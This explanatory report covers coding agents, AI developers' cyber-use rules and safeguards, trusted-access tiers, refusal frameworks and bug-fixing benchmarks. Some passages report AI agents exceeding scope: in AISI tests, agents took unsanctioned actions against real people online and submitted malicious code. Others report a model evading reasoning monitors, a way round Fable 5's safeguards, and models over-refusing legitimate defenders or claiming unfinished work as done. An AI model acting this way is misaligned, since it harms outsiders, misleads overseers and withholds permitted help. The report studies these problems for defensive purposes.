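# Language models as coding and bug-fixing tools, and how well they keep to the rules on offensive cyber use

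## What coding models do and what rules they work under

A large language model is a program that generates text a small piece at a time, after training on a very large amount of text. Much of that training text is computer code, and people now routinely use the models to write software and to find and fix bugs. Some bugs are security flaws, and knowing where they are helps both the people who maintain the software and anyone who wants to break into it. The companies behind the strongest models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore publish rules on security work and build controls to enforce them. These controls can fail by allowing a model to help an attacker or by blocking it from helping a defender. A model working on a permitted task can also go beyond that task without anyone asking it to.

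### How a model becomes an agent

On its own, a model can only return text. A programmer who pastes in a broken function gets a corrected one back, but still has to copy it into the file, run the program and report any errors. A coding agent does those steps itself. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of the adoption of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, defines one as a language model "running in a loop with tool access" that aims to complete a given goal. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like list files, search them and run the project's tests, which are short programs that check whether the software behaves as it should.

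*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A control program sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the control program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, which may be after hundreds of requests. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, gives a typical sequence for the instruction "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

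A working coding agent needs very little code. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built one called Ark in 1,471 lines of Python, including 18 for the loop itself. Using a small OpenAI model, Ark solved 8 of 10 software maintenance tasks. Two freely downloadable models that Valente tried earlier in the project often failed to follow the agent's reply format or produce usable changes. Ten tasks is a very small test, but these results are consistent with the judgement in *Agentic Much?* that the model contributes more to an agent's performance than any other part.

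The tests show whether the model's change worked. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), a paper on automated program repair, describes running tests as these agents' main source of feedback. But it also notes that Agentless, an older system, gets competitive results by locating and repairing a fault without repeated test runs.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A bug is any fault that makes software do the wrong thing. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make the software do what its owner forbids. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a definition page from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the term as a matter of breaking a security policy, including an unwritten one. It lists causes other than faulty code, such as bad configuration or unexpected interactions between systems. An agent that searches only the code can therefore miss a vulnerability in the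 program's configuration.

An exploit is an input or program that makes use of a vulnerability. Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, a set of course definitions, describes it as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. A patch is a code change meant to remove a bug or vulnerability, though some patches don't work. A publicly known vulnerability usually gets a CVE identifier, which the CVE Program assigns so that everyone discussing the flaw knows they mean the same one. In this report, "CVE" means an entry in the program's public catalogue. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers have not yet learned of, and it has no entry.

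Researchers often measure security skill with capture-the-flag exercises. The player, human or machine, must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Scoring is easy because the string is either right or wrong. The exercises also avoid harming real systems.

Finding a flaw in code helps both people who want to fix it and people who want to exploit it. Suppose a web shop calculates each bill by multiplying price by quantity, but doesn't check that the quantity is above zero. Someone who reads the code notices that an order for minus one kettle would produce a negative bill, so the shop would owe the customer money. After that, little work remains for either the programmer, who can fix the flaw by rejecting any quantity below one, or a cheat, who can exploit it by placing such an order.

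A careful programmer would write a test that orders minus one kettle, watch the shop accept it, add the check, and confirm that the shop now rejects the order. That test is an exploit by the definition above. A coding agent that relies on tests needs a similar test whenever it has to confirm a security repair, so a rule against ever writing exploits would also make patches harder to check.

Security people call skills that help both attackers and defenders "dual-use". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, says that the same language model capability that lets an attacker exploit a weakness lets a defender patch it first. The overlap is only partial, however. Turning a flaw in a modern browser into a working attack can take far more effort than correcting the faulty line, and some products of that effort have hardly any defensive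 use. Anthropic accepts that "all security capabilities are dual use" but singles out a group, including ransomware and data-wiping programs, that helps attackers far more than defenders.

### What the published rules allow and forbid

Usage rules are the terms on which a developer lets people use its models. On security work, both companies' rules turn mainly on permission.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to discover or exploit vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner". Other banned activities include gaining unauthorised access, creating or distributing malware (software built to do harm) and conducting denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working. These rules do not prohibit security research, testing or tool development on systems the user owns or operates, with the owner's authorisation, or within the scope of an authorised bug bounty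 programme (a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws) or disclosure policy. Looking for flaws in a copy of open-source software running on one's own computer therefore seems to be allowed, since the user operates that system. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* introduced these rules in 2025, citing the risks that came with more capable agents.

OpenAI's general rules are much shorter. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", including malicious or abusive cyber activity. A separate Cyber Abuse Policy gives the detail, and people must accept it before they get reduced restrictions for security work. According to OpenAI's help page for that scheme, the policy covers dual-use activity carried out "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization".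 The last condition matters for agents, because a tester with permission to examine one server breaks the rule by going on to a second, even with good intentions. A longer version of the policy, in OpenAI's terms for enterprise applicants, expressly allows malware and vulnerability analysis, incident response, responsible disclosure and the planning of authorised attack exercises, unless the work enables real-world harm or targets live systems without authorisation.

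The model receives only text, so it can't verify whether a user has permission. Two people can send identical requests about the same program when only one of them owns the server, and a user can lie about having permission. Drafting the rules more carefully can't solve this problem, so the companies add other controls.

### How the companies enforce the rules

The first control is refusal training, which adjusts the model itself, through examples and feedback, so that it declines certain requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts flagged as potentially high-risk. Astra's measured refusal rate therefore depends partly on whose account the tester used.

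Classifiers work outside the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes a classifier as a small automated system that detects a potentially harmful request or output and blocks the response. Anthropic sorted cyber activity into four groups for its model Claude Fable 5. IT Brief New Zealand lists them as prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The classifiers blocked the first two.

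So the classifiers block some high-risk dual-use work that the usage rules allow when the system's owner has agreed to it. Anthropic acknowledges this in the policy, which states that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". This report uses "over-refusal" to mean the refusal of a request that the usage rules allow. Some over-refusals are mistakes. When OpenAI announced its limits on Astra, Fortune (2026) gave the hypothetical example of a model mistaking a request to find and patch a vulnerability for an attempted attack. Other over-refusals are deliberate and result from a cautious setting.

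OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also lists offline detection and threat disruption, which means looking for abuse in past activity and acting on it. OpenAI can close an account this way, but the user still has any answers already received.

Account checks address the lack of information about permission more directly, by verifying who the user is. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual applicant needs a government-issued photo identity document and may have to take a live selfie; an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work, and those who are approved get a model with fewer cyber restrictions, at a level that depends on the work. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme called Daybreak. This report calls such arrangements trusted access. Under the stated rules, neither scheme is necessary for routine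 defence. Anthropic says ordinary users can review code, patch known issues and sort through security alerts without approval. Denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent stay forbidden for everyone, including approved users. An identity check also cannot show whether a user has permission to test a particular server.

### The limits written into a task

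The remaining layer of rules comes mostly from the person who sets the task. In security work, scope means the systems and actions that a task authorises. A company that hires testers to attack its network might allow attacks on two servers, rule out a third because customers depend on it, and forbid any change to stored data. When the tester is an AI agent, these limits usually go into the prompt as ordinary sentences.

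Written limits can be mundane, and developers often add them after something goes wrong. Valente noticed that the model inside Ark sometimes proposed changes to files it had never read, and added a line to the instructions forbidding this. The instructions grew from 13 lines to 33 over the project and ended up longer than the loop they govern.

Some products back their written instructions with technical limits. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files they can alter and whether they can reach the network, and it describes these permissions in the prompt. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code offers several permission modes. In one, the agent must get approval before each file edit or command. In another, a classifier reviews most actions in the background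 and blocks the risky ones.

These technical limits often allow more than the task requires. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command that the user could, so an agent sent to fix one test may well be able to do much more. The user can undo its file edits, but not its actions on remote databases or live services. Agents may also lose instructions during long jobs, because a model retains nothing between queries. The control program resends the history each time, and when the history grows too long, the program replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the process. A sentence about which servers to leave alone could be lost this way, and Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file that loads at the start of every session.

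### Three meanings of "breaking the rules"

When people say that a model broke the rules on hacking, they may mean that it helped with a forbidden request, that a user got around its refusal, or that an agent went beyond its task without being asked. Each needs its own evidence, because a good result on one is only a weak sign that the model will do well on another.

Plain help is when a user openly asks for something the usage rules forbid and the model does it. Researchers measure how often this happens by sending the model a set of forbidden requests and counting the ones it carries out. The count means little without a matching set of permitted requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score but be useless to defenders. Whoever builds the two sets must decide which requests count as authorised, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

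A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training or filters are meant to prevent. Researchers test jailbreaks on requests the model would refuse if asked plainly, to measure how well it resists someone who keeps trying. The result depends on the attackers' skill, time and budget, so a low success rate may not hold for later attempts. Averages can also mislead, since one jailbreak that works on nearly any request could matter more than a hundred that each work once. Anthropic bans jailbreaking without prior authorisation, and OpenAI bans "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". Read literally, those terms require outside researchers to get permission before testing how well the safeguards work.

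An agent can exceed its scope while working on a legitimate task, by entering a system the task did not cover or by getting around a restriction. Refusal rates are almost useless for measuring this, because the user's request contained nothing to refuse. Instead, a researcher has to give the agent permitted work, leave a forbidden shortcut available, and record what it does. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents' actions comply with its rules, so a user can be held responsible for a step they never requested and may never have seen.

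In its safety work on Astra, OpenAI similarly distinguishes malicious use of the model from unauthorised actions the model takes on its own, and tests the two separately. To test for misuse, it runs a set of cyber jailbreaks and counts refusals. To test for unauthorised action, it gives the model very hard or impossible exploit-writing tasks, with surrounding security infrastructure as bait, and checks whether the model targets the infrastructure instead of the task. OpenAI ran the bait test without its production safeguards blocking anything, so the results describe the model's own tendencies, not what a customer would see in the finished product.

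## Four views on what models should do when asked about intrusion

Developers and researchers disagree about how a model should answer requests for help with intrusion, because it can't verify whether a user has permission to attack a system. OpenAI and Anthropic give the public a restricted model and vetted users a less restricted one. Some security researchers argue that refusals, as currently designed, hinder defenders more than attackers. Others want models to decide on better grounds than what users say about themselves. After an accident in its own testing, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, concluded that evaluators need to put firm limits around a model and shouldn't rely on its restraint. These views overlap, and some of the proposals would work well together.

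### A guarded model for the public, a freer one for vetted users

Most people who use a strong coding model never ask it to attack anything. Withholding the whole model would deny them its other skills, while releasing it without restrictions would give attackers the same help as defenders. The companies therefore restrict only the dangerous part and lift the restriction for people they have checked. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that early access also gives selected defenders time to find and fix flaws before models of similar ability reach the public or malicious actors.

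On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that block risky cyber work. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, any gap between their test scores comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards had little effect on the score.

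Fable 5's classifiers are more of a hindrance in security work, where they block exploit development and penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic accepts that security professionals do both routinely, but intends to block both until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Fable may look for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can already find, because attackers gain little from one more tool that finds them. The classifiers are meant to stop it from finding vulnerabilities that those models would miss. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, since nobody knows how well hidden a flaw is before finding it.

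Anthropic also deliberately blocks many requests that it thinks are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so if a classifier misjudges a request or a jailbreak gets slightly past it, the model's answer is usually still harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It expected the extra blocks to frustrate users, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

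When a classifier fires, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 returned to service in July. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back to Fable, but Anthropic warns that the safeguards may fire again if the original request is still in the conversation. Opus can also block the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and 5.5 have their own safeguards, which either block a narrow set of risky requests or send them to an even weaker model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, adds that Fable 5 can also be set to refuse outright. Anthropic describes the switch to Opus for Fable 5 and 5.1, and confirms that safeguards on the Fable models in general block or limit performance in risky areas.

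An episode in June showed how pressure on a developer can lead it to flag more harmless requests. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model produced code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, so by its account the technique had given attackers nothing new. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine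 coding and debugging.

For people whose work the public model blocks, both companies offer trusted access at several levels.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
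| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research |

Anthropic introduced its three access levels on 6 October, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) moved the original group of Mythos users to Specialized Access. Every level includes Mythos 5.2, so an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains open-source software can apply to use it for defensive work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days. Red Team Access requires much more evidence, and a decision should take two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews.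 A company's in-house attack team must document its security programme, name the team's lead and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That last condition covers permission as well as identity, but Anthropic still has to rely on the applicant's own statement. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

OpenAI's scheme is Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. The company added the Blue and Red levels on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Individual applicants need a physical security key and an identity check. After approval, OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards in place until the customer turns Daybreak on. Blue reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but only Red reduces them on GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.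 OpenAI's specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval on top of Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, so independent researchers have no ordinary route to a less restricted version of either Astra model. When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards on 1 September, it said access through Blue would follow, but it was still working on this in November.

Astra gets stricter treatment because OpenAI rates its cyber capability "Critical", a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The rating comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to measured capabilities. A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity level, in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention. It also qualifies if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start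 to finish against well-protected targets.

OpenAI's reason for saying Astra qualifies matches the first condition. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working exploits. The rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, so members of the public may not be able to get the same work out of it. It requires OpenAI to have stronger safeguards during development as well as after release. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the assessment and judged its own safeguards sufficient.

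Both companies admit that tiers have drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction for defenders at launch than it ultimately wants. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* also acknowledges that the extra vetting won't prevent all misuse. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises a different worry, that two AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. *Behold Mythos!* calls the split between Fable and Mythos reasonable "while security teams continue their work", which justifies it only for a time. Once attackers can get an equally strong model elsewhere, restrictions on the public version will mostly affect defenders.

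Anthropic also offers a way to use Mythos without direct access to the model. Its product Claude Security runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer can't prompt Mythos to do anything else, and a person must approve each patch. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly, and that the risk falls sharply when they receive only a patch or an alert. This argument is strongest for patches, because a detailed list of unfixed flaws would also help an attacker. The product's safety therefore depends partly on customers scanning only code they own.

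### The complaint that refusals burden defenders

Under a tier system, someone who hasn't applied for access or is still waiting for it gets the standard refusals. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, argues that these often stop the wrong people. The post draws on a paper by the security team at Scale AI, a company that evaluates models. The team calls the pattern "Defensive Refusal Bias".

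Defenders routinely do things that look like attacks. They take malicious programs apart to see how they work, study exploits to estimate the damage, and scan their own networks for weaknesses. They also use the same technical vocabulary as attackers. A model that treats that vocabulary as a warning sign will refuse many defenders, especially on the tasks where they most need help, and most safety tests count these refusals as successes.

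Campbell's evidence comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The team analysed 2,390 real interactions in which competitors used language models for legitimate defence, and about one in eight ended in a refusal. Models refused more often when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". They refused no requests for log analysis, which seldom use such words. Refusals fell when the researchers removed statements such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), which they had expected to help. Campbell suggests that models treat a claim of authorisation as confirmation that the task is dangerous.

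The vocabulary result may partly reflect the tasks themselves, since requests that mention payloads tend to ask for riskier things than requests about logs. The dataset also can't support Campbell's larger claim that attackers face no equivalent constraint, because it includes no requests from attackers. An attacker using the same model would meet refusals too, so the claim depends on attackers being able to retry, rephrase or switch to an unguarded model more easily than a defender in the middle of an incident. That is plausible, but the competition data don't test it.

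Campbell wants guardrails improved rather than removed. In Campbell's view, models should reason about the purpose of a request instead of reacting to particular words, and developers should measure wrongful refusals as well as wrongful help. Models should also receive authorisation as a signal from the surrounding system rather than as a sentence in the prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI already do something close to this by reducing refusals for verified accounts. But even a two-day review is too slow for a small organisation that discovers an intrusion on a Saturday night and has never applied for verification.

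Anthropic's stated policy for Fable 5 is also closer to Campbell's position than the complaint might suggest. Anthropic classes incident response, log analysis and malware analysis as benign, and considers any block on them probably a mistake. The two disagree about how many such mistakes are acceptable. Campbell published in March, before Fable and Astra came out, so the competition results don't show how often those models block such work by mistake.

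### Better grounds than stated intent

If neither alarming words nor claims of good purpose help a model much in judging a request, it needs other criteria. One research group has proposed judging the request by its technical content, and another by the system it targets.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security company Irregular, describes two requests for exactly the same actions that open with different statements of purpose. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other. Since anyone can lie about their purpose, a rule that depends on it stops only honest or careless attackers. Irregular's experts therefore wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests and rated them while ignoring stated intent. They revised the rating scheme whenever it failed to separate two similar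 requests that seemed to deserve different answers.

The final scheme has five dimensions. They are easiest to see in an ordinary request to scan a private codebase for the kinds of flaws in OWASP's Top 10, a standard list of common web security risks.

| Dimension | What it measures | Scale | The scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of a complete attack the model would carry out | Four levels, from none to near-full automation | Minimal |
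| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user means to attack, in likely and extreme cases | Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic | Low |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that a correct response demonstrates | Four levels, from non-expert to over ten years' experience | Apprentice, with one to three years |
| Defensive benefit | How far the response could improve the user's defences | Four levels, from negligible to essential | Significant |
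| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request | Five levels, from extremely rare to extremely common | Quite common |

Linder and colleagues rate the scan's contribution as minimal because it could show an attacker where to look but provides no exploit. They rate a near-identical request, which also asks for fixes, as quite common. Their category descriptions suggest the other three ratings. The risk is low if the results concern one contained system but would be higher for a hospital's code. The scan follows established methods, which suggests apprentice-level skill. The benefit is significant because the scan covers several kinds of attack.

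A developer then chooses a rule that turns the ratings into a decision. The strictest example rule in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate, and the scan meets both conditions. If the user also asks for an exploit for every flaw, the contribution rating rises to "meaningful", and a rule that uses all five dimensions could refuse the exploits while still allowing the scan.

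The dimensions combine into estimates of a response's value to attackers and to defenders. The value to attackers depends on the harm an attack could do and on how much the response raises its chance of success. The second factor combines the contribution and complexity ratings, because doing a small, easy part of the job gives an attacker little. The value to defenders depends on the benefit and on how many people need it. Linder and colleagues assess harm one response at a time because a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, whereas defensive value builds up across many users. Technical complexity counts toward both estimates, since an expert answer also helps a defender who lacks the expertise. Irregular's shorter account, *Same Request, Different Outcome*, presents this as a move away from asking only whether a request is offensive.

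The scheme's main weakness is that it rates one request at a time. An attacker can divide a job into pieces that each look harmless, as happened in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Linder and colleagues accept that developers would need other controls to catch this. The ratings also depend on the judgement of experts, who sometimes disagreed, especially about how often honest users make a given request. Nobody can rate millions of requests a day by hand, so a developer would have to train a classifier to do it. The scheme also ignores stated intent, which is sometimes good evidence, as when a user announces a plan to rob someone. Linder and colleagues suggest combining their ratings with verified access, so that the same request could get different answers at different levels of trust.

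The other proposal comes from Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, they note that models often decide by looking at the address in the request, and tend to refuse if it belongs to a famous website and comply if it appears to point to the user's own computer. Addresses can mislead, because a practice system can look like a public site and a live system can look like practice. An agent can use its tools to find out what kind of system the target is, then decide using both that evidence and what the user has said.

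Jones and colleagues sort targets into three groups:

- **Red, always refuse.** These are systems where an unauthorised test could cause catastrophic harm. The initial list covers government, healthcare, the power grid and transport.
- **Green, always allow.** These are clear practice targets, such as capture-the-flag servers and dummy sites on the user's own machine.
- **Yellow, decide by context.** This is everything else.

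In realistic settings built around red-group websites, the tested agents examined the target and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now several generations old.

Looking at the target is better than trusting its name, but it shows the agent only what the system is, not whether its owner has agreed to a test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't reliably verify the owner's consent. The problem matters most for yellow targets, where most security work falls and where the proposal gives the least guidance.

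The red group also conflicts with the tier approach. Under an always-refuse rule, a power company's testers would get no help attacking its grid. Anthropic created Specialized Access for that kind of work, reasoning that such systems need skilled testing because their failure would be so serious. An always-refuse rule is safer if vetting often lets the wrong people through, but if vetting mostly works, the rule leaves critical systems less well tested than ordinary ones.

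### Limits that don't depend on the model

Tiers, refusals and target checks are all meant to control what a model agrees to do. But an agent can cause trouble even when the request is legitimate and the user has been vetted, as happened at AISI in July 2026. AISI was testing agents on practice networks with open internet access and, as a trusted partner, had the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents in 10 of 122 runs taking unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm.

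Access tiers would not have prevented this, because they are meant to admit users like AISI. Refusal training would have given the models little reason to refuse, since the task was an authorised exercise. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI now holds that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

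AISI is setting limits in advance on how far an agent could go if it misbehaved. It is adding detailed network controls to its practice systems so that an agent can reach little beyond what its task requires, and staff will have to justify internet access each time. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, because its existing monitoring had raised an alarm only afterwards. New checks will confirm that each task can be solved by the intended route, since an agent may try forbidden routes if a task seems impossible.

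People were the last defence in July, when the maintainer of an open-source project recognised that code from one of the agents was malicious and rejected it. AISI credits human review with stopping some of the worst outcomes but doesn't want to depend on it, because in several cases the harm was narrowly avoided and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

Monitoring also has limits. OpenAI runs monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. However, OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when told to. A network rule that blocks all but a few addresses doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning correctly, which is a good reason to use both.

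AISI addressed these lessons to itself and other evaluators, but they apply at least as much to trusted access. The users who get the least restricted models also have the fewest classifiers between the model and the outside world. Anthropic partly accounts for this by requiring organisations with Red Team or Specialized Access to attest that they control outgoing network traffic. Its list of requirements for Defense Access, which also includes Mythos, has no such condition. But containment can't replace the other approaches, because it works only when the person running the agent wants it, and a criminal will not.

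### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how well models repair security flaws. If their patches often fail, a defender loses little when a model refuses to help, and Campbell's complaint matters less. If Mythos repairs far more flaws than publicly available models do, each maintainer without access to it may be leaving flaws in place that it could have fixed.

The case for tiers also depends on whether the restricted models offer attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Anthropic's findings about the Amazon report suggest that even an exceptionally capable model can fail to do so for a particular technique. OpenAI's Critical rating implies that Astra as a whole does offer attackers something new. The case also depends on how closely attack skill follows repair skill. If a model can be excellent at patching and mediocre at exploitation, developers could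 release it widely and restrict much less.

The test of compliance is whether models and their classifiers can tell forbidden requests from permitted ones. A system that blocks nearly all forbidden requests and few permitted ones would answer most of Campbell's objection and leave less for Irregular's ratings to improve. If refusals still depend on vocabulary and web addresses, there is a strong case for judging requests by their content and targets.

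AISI's position depends most on whether agents stay within scope. If agents cross limits often, or without warning, strict containment has to come before wider access. If newer models almost never cross them, containment protects against a rare failure, but one that could be very harmful with a model able to write its own exploits.

Anthropic's argument from timing implies that defenders with early access will fix important flaws before attackers have comparable tools. Campbell's argument implies that attackers will get the help they want despite refusals, while defenders lose time. Laboratory scores can't show whether either prediction is right, because both depend on what real attackers and defenders do.

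## How well models write and fix ordinary code

Fixing a security flaw is much like fixing any other bug. The model has to find the faulty code and change it without breaking the rest of the program. Current models can do this in long, difficult jobs when a computer can check the result. They are less reliable when success depends on a person's judgement, and they sometimes report work as finished when it isn't.

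### What a bug-fixing benchmark measures

The best-known tests of bug fixing are SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in 2023, and its successors. Each task is based on a past change to a real software project that resolved an issue (a written bug report or feature request) and came with new tests. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it was just before the change, but not the human programmer's fix or the new tests.

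When the agent finishes, a program runs two sets of tests on its version of the code. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it shows whether the agent has fixed the bug. The second set passed before and after the human fix, so it shows whether the agent has broken something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

Passing the hidden tests is good evidence that a change works, but doesn't prove it correct. For the web shop that accepted an order for minus one kettle, a hidden test might place that order and check that the shop rejects it. A change that rejects only a quantity of exactly minus one would pass, but the shop would still accept minus two. Tests can also be too strict. If a test requires an error message that the issue never mentioned, a good fix will fail. And because many of these projects are public, a model's training data may include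 the human fix.

Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 to deal with some of these problems. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including private codebases that models are unlikely to have seen, and the fixes tend to be longer. GPT-5 had solved about three quarters of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the older test that people had checked for quality, but it solved about 23% in Scale AI's first results for SWE-bench Pro. Several generations of models have followed, so neither number describes what models can do now, but the gap shows how much a score depends on the test.

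Passing the tests also doesn't mean that a project would accept the change. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. These faults matter because maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, and a confusing repair can make the next flaw harder to spot. The report dates from April, before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out, and newer models may do better.

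### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method behind its main chart, which uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

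METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. Each model then gets six attempts at each task. Human reviewers examine runs that look like cheating and correct the scores if necessary. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write that curve is:

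P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For an 80% chance, t has to equal h × 4^(−1/β). If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours.

An agent's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on any one task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running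 an agent again on a bug it failed to fix may therefore not help.

By early 2026, METR had too few tasks that the strongest models couldn't do, so it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update published on 20 November, added harder tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of these would take people far longer than the original tasks, and METR found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

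*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days (a little over four months) for models released since 2023, which is roughly a sevenfold increase each year.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more certain than its estimate of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, which would put a 16-hour horizon anywhere between about 7 and 37 hours. The trend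 could be biased if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

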